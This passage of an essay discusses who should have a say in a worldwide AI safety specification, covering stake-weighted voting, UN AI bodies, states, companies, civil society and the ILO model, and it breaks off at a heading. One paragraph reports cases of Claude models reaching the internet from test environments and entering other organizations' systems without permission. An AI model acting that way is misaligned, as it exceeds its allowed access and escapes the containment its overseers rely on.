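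$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01$$

That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 1 per cent could demand nearly everything in return for not harming anyone. Equal weight therefore seems to need a limit on which preferences count, or at least a much safer fallback.

Russell also rejects AI that is loyal only to its owner, since an owner who cares nothing for other people could have it harm them. The economist Robin Hanson disputes this argument in *Russell's Human Compatible*. Societies tolerate loyal employees and lawyers, largely because the law restrains the people they work for. If the law could restrain owners of powerful AI just as well, the systems would not need to weigh everyone's preferences, though lawmakers would still have to.

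### Unequal stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the general rule should be to share power over a decision in proportion to each person's stake, rather than equally. A person's stake is how much the options differ in their effect on that person's flourishing, so strong feelings alone are not enough. On this view, equal votes are right where stakes are roughly equal, as they usually are in national elections.

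They back this with a theorem about voting between two options, x and y. Person i's vote has the weight

$$w_i=\big|f(I_i(x))-f(I_i(y))\big|$$

where Iᵢ(x) measures how well option x serves that person's interests. The function f can give priority to people who are badly off. If f is the square root, for example, a rise from 1 to 4 counts for as much as a rise from 100 to 121.

If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests better, x wins exactly when the sum of f(Iᵢ(x)) over all voters is larger than the sum of f(Iᵢ(y)). The weighted vote therefore always ranks options by that sum, so it can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as simple majority voting can. If f makes no adjustment for the badly off, the vote ranks options by total welfare. Russell's utilitarian AI would therefore give people a proportional say rather than an equal one, unless it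 rescaled their preferences first.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would still hold a vote when someone can measure the stakes this well, because we can know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they want. A rule for AI-controlled sea walls fairly obviously matters more to people in the Ganges delta than to people in Bolivia, but only the people in the delta can say which rule they want.

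Measuring stakes is harder when people disagree about what a good life is. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that the measure has to come from a theory of justice. Choosing one is difficult even within one country. In a worldwide decision, whoever chose the theory would have a large influence over the result, and people given low weights would have good reason to suspect the choice. Equal votes avoid this problem because they only require counting people.

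Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that doesn't require measuring how much each person has at stake. Everyone would get the same total voting power and could divide it among decisions as they liked. Someone in the delta could use most of hers on the sea walls and little on DNA screening. The weakness is that a person with a great deal at stake in every decision gets no more voting power than a person with little at stake in any.

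The case for equal votes is strongest on questions where people have similar stakes. What probability of human extinction to tolerate is probably one such question, since everyone alive has a life to lose, although the young would lose more years. People's stakes differ more on a clause about one region's water or one group's medicine. Giving people a say in proportion to their stakes seems more like a refinement of equal counting than an alternative to it, because it also starts from the equal importance of each person's interests.

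### Minorities that keep losing

Under majority rule, a majority with little at stake can impose a great loss on a minority. People who lose a national election can hope to win the next one, but a specification may last for decades, and some minorities, such as reindeer herders, will never be a majority of humanity. If most voters choose a definition of harm that omits the loss of pasture, a system could be proven harmless under that definition and still destroy the herders' way of life.

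Low turnout sometimes lets a minority win a vote, but it is not a reliable way to protect vital interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey imagine a vote in which 40 per cent of people have high stakes and 60 per cent have low stakes. If the whole minority votes, it wins as long as fewer than two-thirds of the majority vote.

A stronger protection is to limit what people may vote on. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) thinks that ideally there would be no limit on who gets a vote, but that there should be limits on what voters can decide. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive both individual rights and voting weights from the same principle. For example, a person's beliefs are almost entirely their own business, so others should have no power over them.

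Yudkowsky refused to build a bill of rights into his starting procedure. He thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he saw the attempt as programmers taking over the world. He admitted that 80 per cent of humanity might then vote to disenfranchise the other 20. His modesty is attractive, but leaving the rights out is also a decision by the programmers, and the people harmed by it would be the least able to reverse it.

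The herders have reason to fear equal weight combined with bare majority rule, but that is not an objection to equal weight itself. People with equal weight could give minorities a veto, or require much more than a majority for any clause that threatens somebody's way of life.

### A vote without a public

Dahl argued that people should have an equal say in their own government, but he doubted that democracy could extend to international bodies. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), he argued that citizens struggle to control foreign policy even in established democracies, and that they would have even less control over a distant international organization. Popular control needs public debate, political competition and enough of a common political culture to survive serious conflicts. The philosopher David Miller similarly argues that democratic deliberation depends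 on trust and a shared identity, which people often have within a nation but not across humanity. Without them, voters have little reason to listen to each other or accept a painful defeat.

A defender of equal say can reply that public debate often develops after institutions are set up. India held national elections among speakers of hundreds of languages, many of whom could not read, and a national politics grew up around those elections. But India already had a national movement and a government before it held them, so the example only partly answers Miller.

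People need far less mutual understanding to agree that an AI system must not start a pandemic than to agree on humanity's long-term future. If the system is going to be built anyway, the lack of a world public is a problem for every way of specifying it, since a treaty among diplomats or a standard written by companies would not come out of a worldwide debate either. Dahl might have accepted such a result as long as nobody called it democratic.

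Yudkowsky's procedure would create a sort of simulated public by predicting how people's views might develop if they grew up further together. Even a perfect prediction would not give people the control that Dahl cared about, because they would not take part in the conversation themselves.

### Countries that want to decide for themselves

A world vote could also override the decisions of a self-governing people. Suppose a country has decided, after years of argument, that AI systems may help terminally ill patients die, and a majority of the world's voters then adopts a specification that forbids it. Many of those voters have no stake in how that country treats dying patients.

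Brighouse and Fleurbaey would leave such a matter to the country, because they think power should lie with the people a decision affects. For the same reason, they say the worldwide effects of many decisions now call for some kind of world government. Pogge's nested units divide authority in a similar way. A specification could do the same, with a short list of worldwide prohibitions that everyone has an equal say in and local clauses for everything else. Someone would still have to decide which clauses are local, and a country that cares about governing itself is unlikely to leave that to a world majority.

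## The case for states as the parties

International law gives some protection to a country that wants to keep a decision for itself, because a treaty generally binds only the states that accept it. For example, a country that allows assisted dying can refuse to join a treaty that would stop its AI systems from helping with it. People who want states to agree on the safety specification usually see this as an advantage. They add that states can make firms obey rules, that many governments answer to voters, and that states already have forums for negotiating.

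### What a state can promise

States can enforce the rules they agree on, while a worldwide electorate could approve a rule but would have no inspectors to check compliance. For example, almost every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Each must pass criminal laws that ban chemical weapons for everyone on its territory, including companies, and must admit international inspectors to private plants that handle certain chemicals. The treaty still binds a country when its government changes. A treaty on AI could similarly require governments to license large data centres and shut down any powerful system that runs without a gatekeeper.

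States also break their promises. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. States can also withdraw from the convention on 90 days' notice. A similar clause would be worrying in a treaty about an AI system that is hard to switch off.

Nobody can give orders to another country's police, so a government has to agree before it enforces a specification, and it will probably want a say in return. The power to enforce is not in itself a reason to be a party, since police officers enforce laws they had no special part in writing. The need for a government's agreement is a strong argument for including the few states that host large AI companies or data centres, but a very weak one for including Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people and no AI laboratory to regulate. Tuvalu's claim to a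 seat has to come from its people's right to govern themselves.

### Rawls on peoples

John Rawls gave the best-known philosophical defence of that right in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined representatives of different peoples choosing the rules of international conduct without knowing how large, rich or powerful their own people was. He thought they would agree to honour treaties, respect human rights, and treat one another as equal parties to the agreements that bind them. A representative who might be speaking for a small country such as Tuvalu has a reason to want equality between peoples.

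Rawls rejected representing individuals directly because he thought it would in effect require every society to become liberal, and he wanted room for what he called "decent" peoples. A decent people may have no competitive elections, but it is not aggressive, it secures basic human rights, and its government consults the society's groups and answers their objections. His example was Kazanistan, an invented country where only Muslims can hold high office but people of other religions can worship freely. Rawls feared that if liberal societies refused to respect such a people, this would cause bitterness and make reform less likely. He also agreed with Kant that a world government would be either a despotism or a fragile empire full of civil wars.

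Cosmopolitans object that a Christian in Kazanistan who wants equal rights is represented by the people who deny her those rights. Rawls could reply that her government at least has to hear her objection. This protects her, though much less than a vote would.

Rawls's argument also covers fewer governments than the United Nations does. He chose the word "peoples" partly because he did not accept that states may treat their own populations as they like. "Outlaw states", which refuse to comply with reasonable international rules, have no part in making the agreement. Anyone who uses Rawls to defend seats for states must therefore either accept a test of how governments behave or find another argument for seating governments that would fail it.

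### How the United Nations seats the parties on AI

Before 2025, most countries had little part in international agreements on AI. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) cites a UN finding that only seven countries, all developed, belonged to all the main initiatives. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote. The resolution set up two bodies with a much wider membership, and it covers only civilian AI.

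The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General holds an open call, gives "due consideration" to nominations from member states, and recommends a list of 40. The General Assembly then appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied for the first Panel, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

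The members of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI are neither parties nor representatives. The IISD's *UN Secretary General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the Secretary-General's list included an expert from Saint Kitts and Nevis. That expert has no instructions from the country's 47,000 people. The Panel's yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". If the UN ever worked on a safety specification, a body like this could help with the world model, but others would decide what probability of harm to tolerate.

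States nevertheless treated the appointments as political. The General Assembly held a recorded vote in February 2026 at the United States' request. It approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2 (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the Panel and its companion body a "significant overreach". Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour, the Inquirer reported.

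Ukraine supported the Panel but had serious reservations about Russia's nominee, because he reportedly helped to run a large state-owned bank. Since the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not oppose him without withholding support from the other 39. A safety specification would raise the same problem if states had to accept or reject it as a whole.

The vote also leaves 72 of the 193 member states uncounted. Some delegations may have been absent. A state can also lose its vote if it falls two years behind on its UN contributions, so even "one state, one vote" has a condition that is harder for poor countries to meet.

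### What the Geneva session did

The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss AI. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, choose the topics and write a summary. As the first session opened, Secretary-General António Guterres said that it gave "every country a seat at the table", in the words of the ITU release. Resolution 79/325 gives countries the right to speak and take part in discussions, but it doesn't give the Dialogue any power to make rules.

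The first session met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so at least 30 member states were missing. All 193 were invited, but *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes them all as having been at the table. The terms on which companies, researchers and civil-society organizations attended raise separate questions about who admits them.

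Delegates discussed the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. The Panel presented its first report, and its co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about growth and adoption. The chance to speak clearly mattered to smaller countries. Co-Chair Egriselda López of El Salvador recalled a delegate from a small country saying, "We are here not to be a footnote," according to the automatic transcript of the closing session, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

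Over six months, the preparations for the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions, which give some evidence of what governments want. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. Submitters are not a random sample, and a health ministry with no computers may reasonably see capacity as a safety issue. Still, if only governments had seats, safety might have to compete with demands for access to the technology.

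The Co-Chairs published an 18-page summary in September. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise as long as countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
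- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A state that ignored all four points would break no law and face no penalty. A week before the session, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) warned in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration* that it could be only symbolic unless it ended with a short list of tasks, named people responsible for them and regular reporting. At the close, the other Co-Chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, repeated a challenge to bring "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" to the next session, which suggests that this one had not produced many.

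The agreement on human rights may be weaker than the summary implies. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the statements delegations submitted. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The statements of the European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly refer to human rights law. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and had spoken for the group in the vote on the Panel, so a bloc's common position can omit something one of its members wants. In a negotiation over the word "Harmed", a bloc could drop unlawful detention or loss of privacy in the same way.

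The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder. Its Co-Chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks between governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance. Common understandings would not be a treaty, and they would fall far short of an agreed figure for the probability of a catastrophe.

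*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, who presided over the General Assembly during the Geneva session, as saying that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that she wanted smaller groups of countries to act first, at least to protect children. States already act in smaller groups. At a conference in Shanghai that July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

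Some specialists prefer many overlapping bodies to a single universal one. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that only a distributed network can keep up with the technology. They may well be right about standards and shared research, but a network suits a worldwide safety specification less well, because a single AI system can't operate under several incompatible definitions of harm at once.

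### How few people a majority of states can represent

If states voted on a specification with one vote each, a majority of them could represent very few people. Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, so 97 votes are a majority when everyone votes. Decisions on what the Charter calls "important questions" need two-thirds, or 129 votes. The figures below come from ranking the member states by projected 2025 population in the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* and adding up the populations.

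| Group of member states | Share of votes | Approximate population | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 smallest | 50.3% | 280 million | 3.4% |
| 129 smallest | 66.8% | 720 million | 9% |
| 7 largest | 3.6% | 4.2 billion | 51% |

The 97 smallest members, from Tuvalu up to Israel, could therefore outvote the other 96 while containing about 3.4 per cent of humanity. If each of their governments had only bare majority support at home, fewer than 2 per cent of the world's people would have backed the result. The real minimum is lower, because the Assembly counts only members who are present and vote yes or no.

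This is the worst case, and no real vote is likely to come close to it, because the 97 include Norway, Eritrea, Singapore and Nicaragua, which agree about very little. A more realistic worry is that a rich country could buy the votes it needs. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, found that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent while it held one of the Council's temporary seats. If a specification were worth trillions of dollars to somebody, votes on it would be very tempting to buy, and the smallest states' votes would probably be the cheapest.

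Defenders of equal votes for states can say that the calculation assumes a power the General Assembly doesn't have. Its resolutions on matters like AI are recommendations, and no majority can force India to join a treaty. But if an AI system affects the whole world, refusing to join frees India only from the treaty's duties, and Indians would still live with the system.

Requiring every state to consent would solve that problem, but Tuvalu could then block the other 192. In practice, negotiators tend to weaken a text until nobody objects. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) calls this the central tension of any universal process, because including everyone makes the process legitimate but makes it harder to agree on anything substantial.

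A more principled defence is that if peoples have a right to govern themselves, a small people has it as much as a large one. In a worldwide vote of individuals, all of Tuvalu's citizens together would have about one vote in 870,000, although they could lose their whole country if an AI system that managed the climate made a mistake. Equal votes for states would protect them much better, but would also give Tuvalu as much say as India on questions where Tuvalu has no special stake, which is hard to justify to Indians. Some people would therefore weight states' votes by population, or require a majority of people as well as of states.

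### Governments that nobody elected

A vote of states is even less representative if many governments do not speak for their people. The V-Dem Institute, which rates how democratic countries are, estimated in its *Democracy Report 2025* that 72 per cent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. It counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies.

The 72 per cent depends heavily on India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, a state whose multi-party elections fall short on freedom or fairness. Many Indians would dispute that classification. Counting India as a democracy would cut the share to about 54 per cent, still a majority of humanity.

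Democracies make up about half the states in V-Dem's count but have only 28 per cent of the people. Equal votes for states therefore give elected governments more influence than votes weighted by population would, as long as governments cast the votes in both cases.

Whether a government is elected matters more for some clauses than for others. A dictator and his subjects all want to avoid an engineered pandemic, so he may represent them tolerably well on that, but he will represent them very badly on whether an AI system may help the police find his critics. He may insist that the definition of harm exclude anything a government lawfully does to its own citizens, and the people with the most to lose from that exception will not be at the negotiations.

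One reply is that recognising a government need not mean approving of it. States sign treaties with whoever controls a territory because that is who can carry them out. Mexico's foreign minister, Genaro Estrada, announced a policy of this kind in 1930, saying that his country would stop judging the legitimacy of foreign governments. On this view, giving North Korea a seat acknowledges that its government decides what happens in North Korean data centres.

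The UN does not consistently give a country's seat to whoever controls its territory. In 2021 the Taliban took Kabul and the army seized power in Myanmar. For years afterwards the General Assembly put off deciding who should represent the two countries, so envoys of the fallen governments kept the seats. These envoys had no police force that could enforce a treaty.

A seat also gives a ruler something to trade. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Pogge criticised the practice of letting anyone who seizes power borrow money and sell natural resources in the country's name. He thought this rewards coups and helps dictators stay in power, while their people are left with the debts. A vote on a worldwide AI specification would be another such privilege. A dictator could trade it for aid or weapons, and his successors would have to live with the specification.

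The other main reply is that an agreement without autocracies would leave out states whose compliance it needs. Tanner and colleagues cite the Panel's estimate that China has about 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. If China rejected the specification, its developers could build what the specification forbids, and firms elsewhere would have a strong reason to demand looser rules. Excluding autocratic governments would also leave most of humanity without a representative, unless there were another way to hear from their citizens.

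The compliance argument is weaker for most autocracies, which have hardly any advanced AI industry to regulate. Needing a government's compliance is also a reason to bargain with it, but doesn't necessarily justify giving it an equal vote on every clause. Democracies could write the specification and invite others to join, but a government that didn't help write the rules may well refuse to follow them.

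### People whom no government speaks for

Even if every government were elected, some people would have no state to speak for them. The UN's refugee agency counted about 4.4 million people in 2024 who were stateless or whose nationality was undetermined, and it believes the true number is higher. Many are Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, where the law denies most of them citizenship. Over a million Rohingya refugees live in Bangladesh. Its government can describe their situation at the UN, but it has its own interests, including seeing them return to Myanmar.

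Taiwan is a functioning democracy and makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, but it has no seat at the UN. It has 23 million people, more than each of about 130 member states. A specification agreed only by UN members would leave out the people of Taiwan, although their factories would be important to enforcing it.

Minorities with citizenship may do little better. The Sámi, some of whom herd reindeer, live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia and are a small minority in each. Each government may decide that a new mine or wind farm matters more than their pasture, and because the Sámi are split between four states, no government has to put them first.

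States can partly correct this without giving up their own seats. The Arctic Council, a forum of eight states, gives six indigenous peoples' organizations, including the Saami Council, a right to full consultation. These organizations can speak at meetings, but only the states decide. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the Sámi could ask for a clause on pasture, but the states could still leave it out.

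## The case for seats for firms and civil-society groups

Some people want private organizations to have more power over a worldwide AI specification than the Saami Council has in the Arctic Council. They often group AI companies and civil-society groups as "stakeholders" or "non-state actors", but the reasons for including each are very different, and it's easy to accept one and reject the other. A company builds the system and would have to make it follow the specification, while a campaign group may speak for people whom governments and companies both ignore.

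### What AI companies can offer

Companies control the most powerful models, so their engineers would have to build and maintain any gatekeeper that a specification requires. If the engineers think a clause is unworkable, they may comply with it only on paper. The clause is much easier to fix if they raise that objection before it is final.

Companies also have information that nobody else has. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Anyone writing a rule against unauthorized access would want to know how these incidents happened, and most of the records belong to the companies. The companies also have a motive to play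 down their failures.

The need for cooperation is a weaker reason to give seats to companies than to governments, because a government can order a company on its territory to comply. Governments make carmakers fit seat belts without giving them a vote on road safety. The argument is stronger if officials can't check compliance without the company's help. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, warn that public institutions struggle to attract the talent they need and depend on consultants or the AI companies themselves at every stage of policymaking. They see this dependence as a risk to states' sovereignty, and giving the companies votes would probably increase that risk.

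### What civil-society groups can offer

A campaign group can often represent people's interests across borders more easily than a government can. A woman in Nairobi might label data for a company in California. Kenya's government may fear driving the employer away, and California's officials answer to Californians. Groups such as Human Rights Watch have documented low pay, unsafe conditions and sudden loss of work among people who get their jobs through digital platforms (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026).

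Outside groups can also expose what both officials and companies would prefer to hide. In 2021 Amnesty International and the journalism non-profit Forbidden Stories reported that governments had used spyware from the Israeli company NSO against journalists and activists.

Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro add an argument from game theory. States that compete for AI investment may all end up with weaker rules than they would like, and one way out is to bring in more players. This can work only if the new players can change the others' incentives, such as by publishing evidence or going to court. They don't necessarily need a vote. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, for example, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for its work towards a treaty that only states could adopt.

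Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro compare civil society to the Third Estate in France in 1789, which represented at least 97 per cent of the population but had only one of three votes, with the clergy and the nobility holding the others. The comparison is a good warning about giving states, companies and civil society one vote each as blocs. But French voters had chosen the Third Estate's deputies, though indirectly and with most women excluded, whereas the public has not chosen the leaders of today's campaign groups.

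### Macdonald's stakeholder democracy

In *Global Stakeholder Democracy*, Terry Macdonald (2008) tries to show how a group that nobody elected could still represent people democratically. Brandi (2009) sets out the model in a review, *We the stakeholders*. Macdonald calls power "public" when it restricts the autonomy of a group of people in a problematic way, whether a state, a company or a campaign group holds it. In this model, the people affected are the "stakeholder community" and should control that power, wherever they live.

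Suppose a company's AI system operates the dams on a river that runs through three countries. Everyone whose home or water supply depends on the dams would belong to one constituency, and their compatriots in distant cities would not. A river-protection group could represent them without an election if they had two kinds of control over it:

- **Authorization:** they decide which tasks the group may carry out for them, and somebody gives it the means to do so.
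- **Accountability:** they can see what the group does, and there is a way to take its power away if they disapprove.

For example, they could tell the group to negotiate a limit on sudden releases of water. If the group gave up their safety in return for a grant, they could have its funding cut.

Brandi objects that the people who fund such groups are often not the people the groups represent. A donor in a rich country may have little in common with an indigenous community in a poor one, and less reason to follow its wishes than a government has to follow its voters'. Groups also lose funding for reasons unrelated to how well they represent people, as many did in the financial crisis. A similar problem exists in AI, where Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, has funded safety groups and also invested in Anthropic. That doesn't show that he influenced what the groups say, but a stakeholder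 might reasonably ask whether he did.

Brandi also points out that only people with enough time, education and money could help tell the groups what to do. An election at least gives everyone one vote. Macdonald herself accepts that deliberation among stakeholders' representatives may deadlock, and proposes that state representatives then vote on the matter. States would therefore decide the hardest questions, which for a safety specification probably include the meaning of "Harmed" and the tolerated probability.

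In her later *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, Macdonald rejects Goodin's near-universal electorate as a practical proposal. To decide who should be included, and where, she starts instead from existing institutions, since researchers can study whom those affect. She adds that people gain little from a place in an institution that cannot serve their interests. She thinks this is one reason companies' "community consultation" so often amounts to public relations.

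On Macdonald's reasoning, reindeer herders would get little from a seat on an AI company's advisory panel. They would get more from a seat in the body that writes the specification, if enough other members shared their interests and would act with them. She concedes that working through existing institutions may preserve injustices or even reinforce them. That is a serious problem in AI, where a few companies already have most of the power that stakeholders would want to control.

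### Erman and Furendal's doubts

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal argue that non-state actors are unlikely to make global AI governance more democratic, because the most prominent ones are the AI companies. Advanced AI is so expensive that breakthroughs come mainly from large corporations and well-funded start-ups. Sechooler (2009) warned that bringing non-state actors into international decisions risked increasing corporate dominance, though civil-society groups might counterbalance it.

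Erman and Furendal distinguish three sources of influence. Companies have epistemic authority because others trust them to judge what counts as knowledge about AI, and market authority because of their economic position. Campaign groups tend to have moral authority because they pursue goals that people generally approve of. None of these makes an organization a "democratic agent", their term for one that decides on other people's behalf with those people's authorization. The authorization can be direct, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when elected governments appoint the European Commission. A company that joins a negotiation has neither kind, so it would represent only itself even if it faithfully passed on what citizens wanted.

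Companies could still be "agents of democracy" by promoting values such as transparency and accountability, provided they don't do so merely to win customers' trust. Erman and Furendal think AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, may already be an agent of democracy. Such agents are useful to democracy but aren't entitled to decide anything for the public.

Erman and Furendal's argument about authorization is convincing, but how prominent companies are depends partly on whom the organizers invite. A body could admit civil-society groups and leave companies out. Democracy Without Borders objects to the usual practice, in which the founders of a "multistakeholder" body select its key members, including at least one from the corporate world. Leaving companies out would not fully answer Erman and Furendal, though, because nobody has authorized most campaign groups either.

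Under the Geneva Conventions, states have given the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor how humanitarian law is applied. Its authority is very limited, since states still make the law. A similar arrangement for AI could let an independent organization check whether systems meet the specification, without giving it a say over whose harm counts.

### Giving evidence and casting a vote

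Companies mostly offer evidence about what a model does, whether a clause is workable and how much it would cost. As witnesses, they would have to persuade the people who decide, whereas their votes would count even if they were mistaken or selfish.

Evidence can be as powerful as a vote when nobody can check it. Suppose a specification tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a power-grid controller causes a major blackout, and only the developer can estimate the chance. If the true figure is 1 in 2,000 but the developer reports 1 in 20,000, the system passes, and the developer has effectively decided the case without a seat. A company's right to give evidence should therefore come with a duty to let outsiders test that evidence.

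In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) want the public to be able to challenge companies' decisions as well as contribute to them. Companies have experimented with public participation, as when Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. But the company running such an exercise usually chooses the questions and decides whether to follow the answers. Cohen and Suzor say that effective challenges need groups that can organise, a separation of powers, and information that does not come from the company.

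A right of challenge would give civil-society groups more power than a witness but less than a voter. For example, a group might be able to suspend a clause until an independent panel had examined the group's evidence. This would suit groups that are good at finding problems but can't show whom they represent. It would help the herders less if the panel agreed with the majority that pasture doesn't count.

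### Whether a company can be a party

A company can be a party in the formal sense because it has goals, can sign agreements, and has a fallback, which is whatever it would earn without an agreement. It is harder to justify counting a company's preferences in addition to those of the people involved in it.

On the cosmopolitan view, firms and civil-society groups shouldn't have seats, because some people who already have seats of their own would count twice. The same objection applies to states, but a state can claim that its citizens govern themselves through it. In a firm, shareholders usually vote by the share, so someone with a million shares has a million times the say of someone with one.

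If the company is a representative instead, it matters whom it represents:

- **Owners:** The fit is reasonably good, because shareholders usually elect the directors. But large investment funds own shares in several AI companies at once, so if each company had a seat, the same fund could have several representatives.
- **Staff:** In most countries employees can complain or leave, but they don't choose the management. Germany is a partial exception, since employees elect half the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 of them.
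- **Users:** They can stop using the product, which is a weak form of control. In 2012 Facebook held a vote on whether users should keep their right to vote on its policies. Most of those who took part wanted to keep it, but turnout was far below the 30 per cent that Facebook required, and the company abolished the right.

A company has a fair claim to speak for its owners, a poor one to speak for its staff and almost none to speak for its users. It can still sign a promise to follow the specification without an equal say in writing it.

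### The International Labour Organization

The best-known international body that gives private organizations a vote is the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that sets standards for work. Each member state sends four delegates to its yearly conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* lets every delegate vote individually, so a worker delegate can oppose her own government. This rule dates from the 1919 peace treaty that founded the organization, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Chapter I.—Organisation*.

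The drafters tried to stop governments from filling all four places with allies. The version of the constitution in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag 1* (2015) requires governments to choose the non-government delegates in agreement with the "most representative" organizations of employers or workers in their country, where these exist. The conference can reject a delegate by a two-thirds vote if it decides that a government broke this rule. If a government names only an employer delegate or only a worker delegate, that delegate may speak but not vote.

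The ILO has 187 members, so a full conference would have 748 votes, with 374 for governments and 187 each for employers and workers. A new convention, as the ILO calls its treaties, needs two-thirds of the votes cast, or 499 if everyone votes. Governments can reach that with either employers or workers but not alone, and employers and workers can't reach it without governments. Small countries such as Tuvalu still have as many votes as large ones such as India, so adding private delegates doesn't solve that problem.

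In June 2026 the International Labour Conference adopted Convention 193 on platform work, such as food delivery and online data labelling, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The convention requires platforms to disclose automated decision-making and provide human review, according to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026). The negotiators therefore dealt with a small part of what an AI specification might cover.

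Governments proposed compromises between employers and unions, according to Bluewin's *L’OIT adopte une convention pour protéger les travailleurs des plateformes numériques* (2026). Before the conference, it was unclear whether the convention would presume that platform workers are employees. It doesn't, and it expressly recognises self-employment, according to Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work*. But workers did get binding rules, some of which apply regardless of employment status. Spokespeople for both sides welcomed the result, The Nation Thailand's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders* reports. Human Rights Watch contributed throughout the drafting but had no vote, so the treaty also shows what a group can contribute through evidence alone.

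Even at the ILO, private delegates vote only on the text of the convention. Each state then decides whether to ratify it, and it will come into force a year after two states have ratified it. The American and New Zealand government delegates voted against the convention, and those of Britain and India abstained, so some large labour markets may never be bound by it. The ILO also can't directly enforce its conventions.

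### Why it works for labour, and what AI lacks

Employers and workers have opposite interests in the same contract, so each side has a reason to check the other's claims. Both exist in every country, and many already belong to organizations whose members pay fees and choose leaders. These organizations often negotiate with each other within their own countries. They can also determine whether a rule works, since a union can report violations or call a strike.

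The arrangement has never represented everyone at work. Many countries have weak unions, and some governments control the unions in their countries. The World Bank has estimated that 435 million people earn money through platforms, and a union that speaks for them in Geneva may have few delivery riders as members.

For AI, developers are the obvious counterpart to employers, but most countries, such as Tuvalu, have no company that builds the most advanced models and so could not send one. Hospitals, banks and electricity companies that use AI exist almost everywhere and have trade associations, so they might be a better choice for these seats. But their interests differ from the developers'. A hospital, for example, would probably want the developer to be liable when a diagnostic system fails.

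It's even harder to find a counterpart to the workers. Unions could speak for people who lose their jobs to AI, and patients' associations for people whom AI systems diagnose. But an engineered pandemic might kill anyone, and no organization has all of humanity as its members. The managers of AI companies could die too, so there aren't two opposing sides as there are over wages. The ILO's design therefore seems promising for particular clauses, such as those on medical AI or automated management, but much less so for the overall limit on catastrophic risk. Somebody would also have to decide which organizations are representative enough to fill the seats, which is difficult without established groups like the ILO's unions and employers' federations.

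### Six companies sign for themselves

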